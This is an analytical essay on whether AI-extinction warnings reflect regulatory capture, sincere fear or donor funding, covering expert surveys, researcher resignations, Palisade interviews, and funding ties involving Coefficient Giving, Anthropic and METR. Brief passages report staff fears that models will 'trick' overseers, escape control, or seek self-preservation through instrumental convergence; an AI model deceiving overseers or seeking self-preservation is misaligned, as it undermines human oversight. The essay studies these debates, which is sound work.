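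Both options for a federal regulator that Washington was considering in September had an obvious weakness of this kind, because both were industry-run (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). Karpf finds a similar weakness in Amodei's embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who can only write a report may leave the company free to do as it likes.

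Research on capture in AI policy suggests the same. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mostly worried about capture that leads to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned the capture of academic research. The interviews record what the experts suspected, and a sample of 17 can't show how often capture happens.

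Sacks and these experts use the same word for nearly opposite dangers. He fears that large companies will get rules so strict that only they can comply, while the experts mainly feared that companies would get rules too weak to matter. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for AI research, so that officials depend less on the companies they regulate. Those remedies would help against both dangers, whether or not the companies' leaders were sincere.

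## Sincere fear of catastrophe as the explanation

Most researchers who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe probably believe it. The fear is older than the field's money and political influence, it appears in anonymous surveys, and a few people have given up pay or shares because of it. The evidence of sincerity is weaker for executives, who have given up much less. Sincerity is also weak evidence that the fear is justified.

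### How to test a belief from outside

Outsiders can't observe a belief, but they can look for the signs of sincerity described at the start, early warnings and personal sacrifices. They can also look at anonymous answers, since someone pretending to be afraid has less reason to exaggerate when no donor, employer or journalist can trace the answers to them. A fourth test is whether people's private conduct matches what they say.

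Each test has a weakness. An anonymous respondent may still want the survey to help a cause, and an early statement is not evidence about people who joined later. People often act against their sincere beliefs, as many smokers do when they smoke despite believing that it kills. A sacrifice can bring fame that partly makes up for it.

### Anonymous surveys

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in AI, which collected no personal information. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

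The group of safety researchers was very small. Field reports that it made up 9.3% of the sample but doesn't give its size. The group's averages on all nine statements are whole numbers divided by seven (1.57 is 11/7 rounded, for instance), so it probably had seven members. The occupation percentages fit a total of 86 people, including eight safety researchers, not 111.

Even with seven people, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between them and the academics. Taking 57 as the number of academics, which is what the percentages imply, and 1.19 as the standard deviation of all the answers, the gap is

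$$\frac{3.27-1.57}{1.19\sqrt{\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{57}}}\approx 3.6$$

standard errors. The bigger problem is who the seven were. Most came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, which also funded Field's work. People who have chosen a fellowship in AI safety are unlikely to think the danger overstated, and in so small a group they may not have felt anonymous. So Field's result shows that a few junior researchers believe what the field says in public. It can't be extended to senior staff or lobbyists.

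In much larger surveys of AI researchers in general, the research group AI Impacts has asked several times for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a median answer of 5% among 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median rose to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

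Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part, and the worried ones may have been keener to answer. The formula used earlier for conservatives shows how much this could matter. If researchers who saw a risk of 10% or more were three times as likely to respond as the others, their true share would be

$$\frac{0.51}{0.51+3\times 0.49}\approx 26\%,$$

which is half the reported figure but still a quarter of the profession. Researchers at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

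These answers are useful evidence about motives because the respondents qualified by publishing on machine learning, whatever their views on safety. Many would gain nothing from new rules for their own field. If people professed fear of AI mainly to win safety grants or help a few companies, few of these respondents should express it.

Two newer surveys are easy to misread as estimates of extinction risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025, who judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. The survey defined a catastrophic outcome as one that killed a million people or cost $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years.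 About 30% found this very plausible and another 33% somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half of the 103 expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so many evidently hold both views.

Where a pollster finds respondents can greatly change the answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the talk was about 50%.

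### What the early writers asked for

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit originally meant to bring about superintelligence sooner. Within a few years he concluded that superintelligence would probably be deadly unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", which Field describes as designing AI to pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. The proposal gave governments no role. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky dismissed strategies that require everyone to cooperate, as a worldwide ban would, and put more hope in technical research.

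Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could end. Some of its remedies involved governments. Bostrom wanted a framework for international action against existential risks in general, and protective technologies to be developed before dangerous ones. A year later he described a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips because someone gave it the goal of making them, and he proposed building in benevolent values from the start.

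The most restrictive early proposal came from outside their circle. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up some research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. He expected this to require inspections like those for biological weapons.

Researchers still mostly proposed technical remedies when companies became interested in AI safety. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who later led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote an influential paper on the subject in 2016. It listed practical research problems, such as how to stop a system from finding loopholes in its instructions. Anthropic was founded five years later, so Amodei can't have been trying to protect its market.

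This history is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fear was invented to justify regulation, because the early writers did not ask for regulation. But they may have left it out because no government would have listened to them in 2004, in which case the absence of such demands is weaker evidence of sincerity than the fear they expressed. Yudkowsky now campaigns for an international halt. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, persuaded Representative Greg Casar that the risk was real, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Casar then co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, so in his case, at least, the argument about extinction came before the demand for a law.

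This evidence doesn't show that people who joined the movement after funding became available are sincere. A graduate who took a well-paid policy job in 2024 may believe what Yudkowsky wrote in 2004, or may have wanted to work in Washington.

### What resigning costs

Resignations are the most visible costly signals. The price has varied a great deal, and for most of them it is not public.

| Who left | Employer and date | What it cost | What reduced the cost |
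|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | A senior position | He was 75 and already famous |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | He expected to lose most of his family's wealth | OpenAI let him keep his equity |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | His salary and all his Anthropic equity | He kept his OpenAI equity and became well known |
| Robert O'Callahan | Google, September 2026 | A generous salary | His stock had presumably vested |

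Kokotajlo, a forecaster at OpenAI, may have made the clearest sacrifice. When he left, OpenAI made his equity conditional on signing an agreement not to criticize the company. He refused, although he estimated that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on these agreements, but his refusal is still evidence of sincerity because he expected to lose the equity when he refused.

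Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned, he publicly said that both companies were "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Anthropic employees have to stay six months before they own any of their equity. Coxon left after four months and gave his up, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

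Someone who wanted only attention could have waited two months and had the equity as well. Coxon also could not count on becoming famous. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", his post reached about a million views in two days, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon's post has reached more than a hundred times as many.

He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That is true, but he still had equity in OpenAI. He could profit if frightening people about AI makes AI companies look more valuable, and he could lose money if it leads to strict rules or lost customers. His statement also accused OpenAI's staff of not having "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which he would be unlikely to say if he were trying to promote its shares.

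O'Callahan made a smaller measurable sacrifice, but he left a better record of what he believed beforehand. In his November 2025 blog post *AI And Jesus In Late 2025*, he wrote that AI would "most likely be disastrous for humanity" and that he considered resigning almost every day (O'Callahan, 2025). He stayed because he thought his work on chip design tools was far removed from making AI more capable. He also wanted strong national and international regulation as a way out of a race that no company could leave on its own.

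Ten months later he resigned. Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reports that he told colleagues their team's goal was to make AI much cheaper and faster, and that he could find practically no other project at Google that wouldn't speed it up. He had picked the date long before, to fit a backpacking trip, and called it a coincidence that it came during a wave of resignations. Google employees who resigned over safety had mostly been there for years, so Axios presumes that their stock had vested. The evidence for O'Callahan's sincerity is therefore mainly that he recorded his belief when few people were reading, described its conflict with his job, and eventually acted on it.

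Not every resignation over safety is evidence of a fear of extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought its safety culture was broken, but Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson's worries are mostly about more ordinary failures. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind because it sold AI to the military without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Both resignations are evidence of principle, but counting them with Coxon's would exaggerate how many people have quit because they feared extinction.

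### Worried employees who stay

After Coxon resigned, two of his senior colleagues publicly agreed with him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within ten years. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

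Posting is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and a reputation for caution has helped Anthropic. But a company that sells itself as the safest developer does not benefit when its head of alignment science says it lacks a plan, especially a few weeks before it hopes to sell shares. Hubinger had also said much the same to his colleagues. His essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which predates Coxon's resignation, is adapted from an internal Anthropic document. In the essay, he calls most current models "pretty well aligned", a concession that someone trying to spread alarm would probably leave out.

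Coxon claimed that public statements usually understate private fear, which is the opposite of what marketing would do. Many executives and senior researchers express fear in private, he wrote, but choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", according to The Washington Times (2026). This is one person's account, but it gained some support in November, when at least 24 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke anonymously to Axios, as Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) reports. They said researchers could not control the most advanced models, and some thought executives were out of touch with the danger. Because they were anonymous, they gained no fame or credit with donors. They may have had other aims, such as winning an argument inside the company, and only Axios knows how it chose them.

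Anthropic's share prospectus is weaker evidence of sincere fear. It lists "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, but companies have to disclose serious risks before selling shares, and their lawyers tend to include anything that might later lead to a lawsuit.

### The Palisade interviews

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might escape human control, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had published 12 of them when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the interviews. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously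 high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

These numbers aren't representative of the companies' staff, and Palisade doesn't claim they are. It found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's founder, is one of the interviewees. He left Anthropic in 2022 to do research that would help policymakers understand the danger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the series is partly a campaigner's project.

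Ladish is also the only person in the published interviews who has worked at Anthropic. Mowshowitz says most interviews of this kind come from former employees because companies discourage current staff from talking about extinction, mainly through social pressure but sometimes by refusing permission. He thinks this is especially common at Anthropic. He argues that this discouragement is evidence against the theory that fear is marketing or a route to regulatory capture, because a company that wanted to frighten the public would be glad to have its researchers say frightening things, and they wouldn't need to resign to speak.

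The argument works well against the crude version of the marketing theory, in which any talk of doom is good publicity, but less well against a more careful version. A company might want its chief executive to describe the danger in an essay that ends with the company's own policy proposals, but not want an engineer to say on camera that nobody knows how to control the product. Anthropic may also have had a legal reason for silence, since American law limits what companies can say while they prepare to sell shares, and the company did not stop Hubinger or Marks from posting.

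According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade in an interview that viewers should distrust what she says because the laboratory pays her. Her salary does give critics a reason to doubt her, but it is mostly a reason to suspect her of playing the danger down.

### Coxon and the press

The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, has the best evidence that Coxon's announcement was planned. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread on X. Although his account was less than a week old and had no followers or earlier posts, three accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. One belonged to Kokotajlo and another to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which had helped organize the July appeal. Over the next two days, Coxon appeared in at least five national news outlets,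 and 27 members of Congress shared his thread.

The newspaper had to conduct its interview before publishing it, so some of this coordination is certain, and the thread was not a lone engineer's impulsive post. Calvin and Kokotajlo could have read the interview and then looked for the account, but more likely, somebody had told them to expect the thread.

Coxon's timing tells us little about whether he believed what he wrote. A sincere person who thinks humanity is in danger, and who can resign only once, has good reason to call a newspaper first and ask well-known allies for help, but a cynic would do the same. The equity he gave up is stronger evidence of sincerity, because it is hard to explain otherwise.

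The coordination does affect how much weight a series of warnings deserves. If two people resign for reasons of their own, each resignation is separate evidence of that person's sincerity. But if a campaign group looked for employees who were ready to quit and helped them do it one after another, alarm would appear to be spreading even though the number of alarmed employees might not have changed. O'Callahan's remark about the backpacking trip therefore helps, since it suggests that at least one of the September resignations was independent.

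The Stanford Review goes much further, describing the resignation, the July appeal and Amodei's September essay as steps in a plan by effective altruists. Its evidence is their jobs, donations, friendships and marriages. The money belongs under the funding explanation. The personal ties show that these people know each other and could have planned together, as one would expect in a field of about a thousand people. The article concedes that a slowdown might well reduce existential risk, and it never identifies the "ultimate motives" it suspects.

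### If they are afraid, why do they build it?

An old objection to the sincerity of people at frontier developers is that nobody who expected a machine to kill everyone would help build it. Employees usually reply that someone will build it anyway and that it is better for careful people to get there first, an answer Nolan reports from both Coxon and Marks. The Algorithmic Bridge puts it more starkly, describing people who go to work each morning believing that "without them, AI will kill us."

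Whether the reply is any good depends on numbers that nobody knows. Let $q$ be the chance that the careful company gets there first, $p_c$ the risk of catastrophe if it does, and $p_r$ the risk if a rival does. Let $p_0$ be the risk if the careful company had never entered the race. Entering reduces the danger only if

$$q\,p_c+(1-q)\,p_r<p_0.$$

Suppose the careful company has a one in three chance of being first, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it wins and 20% if a rival does. The left side is then about 17%. If the rivals would have been just as reckless without it, $p_0$ is 20% and entering lowers the risk. But another competitor makes everyone hurry. If the rivals would have moved more slowly and carefully without it, so that $p_0$ was 15%, entering raises the risk, even though the company entered to reduce it. Two people who fear catastrophe equally can therefore disagree about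 whether to work at Anthropic.

The reply is suspiciously convenient, since it lets people keep a high salary and a clear conscience. Coxon found colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China sometimes "excessive" and thought it helped to justify pushing ahead. Irving thinks companies exaggerate how much they depend on each other and could just stop. But the two-company game described earlier shows why they might be afraid to.

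O'Callahan's account is even harder to reconcile with sincere fear. On a tour of DeepMind offices in 2025, he asked colleagues about extinction and mass unemployment. Most doubted that human-level AI would be good for humanity, but nobody had raised the subject before he did. When he asked whether Google would offer erotic chat, some said they would quit if it did, which suggests they were readier to resign over an embarrassing product than over the risk of human extinction.

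One explanation is that they didn't really believe in the larger danger. Inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of extinction can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty", as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts it, and people seldom change their lives over a number they mean so loosely. Another is that resigning over erotic chat might stop it, or at least end one's own part in it, whereas an engineer who quits over extinction expects the race to go on unchanged. Both explanations are probably true of some people.

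The objection is weaker against employees who work on safety. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, and taking a job to reduce a danger is not hypocritical. This defense fails if safety research also makes the product easier to sell, as it sometimes does. The objection is strongest against people who train more capable models while predicting disaster, as Coxon did until he quit, and against the executives who employ them.

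### Sincere and possibly wrong

Members of a group can sincerely believe something because they learned it from each other. This could easily happen in the AI safety field, where many people read the same forums, work for each other's organizations and marry each other. Someone who came to doubt the danger of AI might lose friends as well as a job.

Field found that respondents who knew the concept of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call AI risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field suggests that many skeptics haven't encountered the arguments. But he also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story, and none changed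 opinions much. If a few minutes with the arguments rarely persuades anyone, people may need much longer to absorb them, those who study the concepts may have been inclined to worry already, or they may pick up the worry from the people around them.

Social pressure can't easily explain everyone's fear of catastrophe. Hinton spent his career in mainstream machine learning and changed his mind about the risk late in it. O'Callahan is a Christian in New Zealand who cites the book of Esther rather than LessWrong, as a rationalist would. The thousands of researchers in the AI Impacts surveys are too many and too scattered to belong to one social circle, although they read the same news. Christiano long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and he joined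 OpenAI's nonprofit board to work on it.

Critics can accept all this and still think the worried researchers are mistaken. Perry Metzger, who chairs a group that wants limits on AI regulation, calls the threats they describe "implausible" and incoherent, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade* (2026). Several of Field's respondents complained that the warnings extend a trend line and assume it will never flatten. That complaint was reasonable in 2024 and is weaker after two more years of rapid progress, but faster progress does not prove that AI systems will turn on people. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who is at least as eminent, puts it close to zero, so at least one of them is badly wrong even though both are presumably sincere.

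## Funding as the explanation

Funding has probably affected who works on AI safety more than what those people believe. A few donors pay for much of the field outside the AI companies, and the largest of them has a financial interest in Anthropic. But the most widely read account of that interest, posted in September 2026, gets several of its main facts wrong.

### Four ways money could matter

| Mechanism | What the record would show | What would count against it |
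|---|---|---|
| Selection: funders pick people who already agree | Grantees held their views before the grant, and people with other views get little | Grants to people who disagree with the funder |
| Conformity: grantees shift their views to please funders | Opinions move after a grant, and grantees avoid criticizing the funder | Grantees who attack the funder, its allies or its investments |
| Upkeep of alarm: groups that depend on fear keep it going | Warnings stay just as loud when the evidence is reassuring | Published findings that a danger is low |
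| Financial gain: funders profit from the policies | Funders own assets that the policies would make more valuable | Funders who support policies that would cost them money |

Selection by donors can greatly skew a field. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people would like to work on AI policy and 300 of them fear a catastrophe. If a donor funds 200 of those 300 and 20 of the others, about 91% of the resulting field will fear a catastrophe, compared with 30% of the applicants. Resignations and early writings are evidence against conformity, but they don't show whether donors selected people for their views.

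### Who pays

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). Coefficient expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest technical grant so far, up to $160 million, went to Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, according to Observer. The listed categories don't include policy work, so Coefficient's total AI spending may be higher.

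The 2025 commitments come to about $319,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 people estimated to work full-time in the field that year. Some of the money pays for computing or for work in later years, and companies pay their own safety staff, but a donor this large can still decide which nonprofits exist.

Coefficient's exact share is uncertain because nobody has a complete total for the field. *AI safety funder bulletin* gives figures for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025. Its published total then rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026, and doubling that increase gives an estimate for the full year of

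$$2\times(266-89)=354\text{ million dollars.}$$

If these two were the only funders, Coefficient's share would have been about 85% in 2025 and 74% in 2026. Its true share is probably lower, since other donors give too.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for most of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from other donors that year, about a fifth of its giving to all causes. Some grantees rely heavily on Coefficient. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, shows $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025 in its donor list, *Support us*.

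Grants from the other well-known funders are harder to total. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The grants listed in Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* range from $55,000 to $548,000, far less than Coefficient's largest. The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and makes grants. Moskovitz and Tuna gave it $1 million about a decade ago, according to Forbes India, and The Stanford Review names it as a donor to Encode AI and Redwood Research.

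Company money could soon exceed all of this. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its co-founders' charitable pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If the founders gave 1% of that to AI safety, the field would receive $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. It would then depend on people whose wealth rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, as critics say it already does.

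### The pull of company pay

Someone who mainly wants money has better options than a safety nonprofit. Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion, so an employee who owned 0.001% of it had $17.5 million in stock. Nonprofits cannot offer stock. One of them, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, pays its fellows between $60,000 and $110,000 a year, according to Freedom Bunker.

Company pay attracts safety researchers as well as engineers, and some people in the field complain that Anthropic has taken a lot of technical talent from everyone else. If money distorts beliefs, this pay should lead many talented people to believe that building advanced AI is acceptable. But the argument is weaker for policy staff, because a politics graduate who could never get an engineering job at Anthropic may find that a grant-funded think tank is the best-paid option.

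### Conservatives and the largest donor

The best-documented case of selection concerns politics. After the 2024 election, a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, posting as lukeprog, confirmed that Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He called the boundaries fuzzy. He wrote that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors and that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for it. He thought the obstacle was a shortage of good proposals.

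A critic in the same discussion estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, so its reluctance gave founders a strong reason not to work with the right. lukeprog rejected the figure, especially for his own team.

A reluctant donor can cause a shortage of proposals, because people seldom write applications they expect to fail. But Good Ventures paid for programs whose fellows work with Republicans, and in 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $189,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. So donors did not exclude the right, though the largest one probably made it harder to start a conservative AI policy group. That donor's reluctance can't explain why conservatives are so rare among technical researchers, whose grants don't depend on policy advocacy.

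lukeprog is himself an example of selection rather than conformity. He wrote that since 2010 he had personally expected superintelligence, if anyone built it under conditions like today's, to kill or disempower nearly everyone. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, so its money cannot have given him the idea.

### What effective altruists expect of each other

A result in AE Studio's 2024 survey seems to show donors shaping opinion. EAs who did not work on alignment gave their highest ratings to global health, animal welfare and research into which causes matter most. But they expected the EA community to put AI risk and other existential risks at the top. On a five-point scale, the average prediction was 4.43 and the average actual rating was 3.84. AE Studio suggested that this gap exists because the main funders care more about existential risk than most EAs do, and EAs mistake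 the funders' priorities for the community's.

Part of the gap may come from the way AE Studio designed the survey. It left alignment researchers out of the EA sample but asked respondents about the whole community, which includes them. Suppose alignment researchers made up a fifth of the community and all gave AI risk a 5. The community's true average would then be

$$0.2\times 5+0.8\times 3.84\approx 4.07,$$

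which would account for about two-fifths of the gap. The EA Survey, with its larger samples, also produced a different ranking.

The claim about funders' priorities is also doubtful. Longterm Wiki cites an estimate that Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder, had given AI safety about $336 million by the end of 2024, only 12% of its total giving. Global health had received the largest share, so the funder's spending at that point looked more like the respondents' own ranking than like their predictions. Spending on AI has since grown greatly, but *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* describes a July 2026 gift, about as large as a whole year's AI safety commitments, to a charity evaluator known mainly for its work on global health.

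Even taken at face value, the result is evidence against conformity in private opinion, because the respondents kept their own ranking while thinking their community disagreed with them. They may have been quieter in public, since people who wrongly believe they are in the minority tend to keep their doubts to themselves. That would make the movement sound more united than it is. Alignment researchers, by contrast, predicted their colleagues' views on research directions quite accurately.

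### Grantees who criticize their funders' friends

A grantee that wanted to please its donors would avoid attacking companies those donors had invested in. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode AI. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, nevertheless published a long list of complaints about Anthropic in autumn 2026.

The list, as Zvi Mowshowitz gives it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes $500 billion in deals for computing power and the October draft bill. It also includes a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. Amodei replied at length, citing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

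Transformer, whose main donor is Coefficient, criticized Public First Action for hiding its donors. In the same article, Transformer reported that a government accountability group saw signs of possibly illegal coordination between the super PAC DreamNYC and the campaign of Alex Bores, a favorite of donors at Anthropic.

None of these cases involves a grantee criticizing Moskovitz himself. The critic who debated lukeprog guessed that an organization could lose its grant if it publicly criticized Moskovitz or Good Ventures. lukeprog answered doubts about grantees' independence with examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticizing AI companies, but he had to withdraw the examples of two journalists because their publication had never received Open Philanthropy's money. Examples of grantees criticizing Good Ventures would have been a better answer.

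### Bass's "Anthropic Network"

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares fund both METR, which evaluates the company's models, and journalism that frightens the public. In his account, Anthropic's growth provides more money for spreading alarm, which brings hype and regulation that help the company grow further. He called this a "regulatory capture machine" and asked Congress to investigate. In *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Protos reported that the post had nearly 5 million views and said it had not verified the claims.

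| Link in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| A foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna owns Anthropic shares | Documented |
| In September 2026 the shares were worth more than $7.7 billion | Overstated, since this was an upper limit |
| They were most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Probably wrong in September, possible since November |
| Good Ventures pays for METR | Documented only for METR's parent organization |
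| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | Wrong |
| Coefficient pays for the Tarbell Center | Documented |
| The Tarbell Center's money causes alarming coverage | Inferred |
| Alarming coverage makes Anthropic more valuable | Inferred |

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and that November Forbes estimated the stake's value at $500 million. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, added that the shares did not go to Coefficient itself.

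The $7.7 billion figure comes from a Forbes estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. That makes $7.7 billion the most the stake could be worth, but Bass wrote that it was worth "more than" that.

Whether the shares are a majority of Good Ventures' portfolio depends on its other assets. Its latest tax filing shows $10.1 billion in total and does not name Anthropic. Suppose that total included the stake at $0.5 billion and that everything else has kept its value. Even at the upper limit, the shares would have made up

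$$\frac{7.7}{10.1-0.5+7.7}\approx 45\%$$

of the portfolio in September. At the company's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, the upper limit becomes $14 billion and the share 59%.

The same figures contradict Bass's claim that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did. Good Ventures would still have about $9.6 billion without the shares, and Moskovitz's separate personal fortune was about $11 billion in late 2025.

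But the conflict of interest is real. The foundation owns 0.8% of Anthropic, so a 10% fall from the company's first-day value would cost it $1.4 billion. By comparison, Coefficient expected its AI safety commitments to pass $1 billion in 2026. Giving away the shares removed Moskovitz's personal profit, but he presumably still cares how much his foundation can spend.

His public statements are decent evidence against the financial-gain mechanism. On the day Anthropic went public, he urged it and every other frontier developer to slow down, and said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", in remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes from the New York Times. The evidence isn't conclusive, because anyone who accepts the cartel argument thinks a joint slowdown would be profitable.

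### METR's donors and its access

METR thanks a long list of donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The list is incomplete, but Coefficient is not on it. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its first large sum, about $17 million from a group of donors. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. Protos doubled this to get an "annualized" $142 million, which assumes METR will raise as much in the next six months.

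The American Conservative wrote that Open Philanthropy pays for part of METR's work. The grants on record went to METR's parent, the Alignment Research Center, for which Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) explains that METR was a team within that center until it became independent in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy at the time of the grants, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models METR would later evaluate. That was a conflict of interest, but nothing on record shows that it softened an evaluation.

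Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is false. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It used to be less strict about employee donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to them if the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts stayed below half of its funding. The current rule will keep METR from accepting donations from Anthropic's newly wealthy employees.

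METR does accept "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models. Barnes listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives. A company can't cut METR's pay, but it could withdraw access to its models, and METR can evaluate little without access. For such reasons, some people in the field would not call METR independent, although they know of no better candidate.

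Anthropic has since given up some of this power. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access comparable to its own risk staff's. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

Anthropic does pay another evaluator. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That annual figure is nearly three times what METR raised in its best half-year. If pay makes evaluators lenient, Accenture is more of a concern than METR, and Accenture has no roots in effective altruism.

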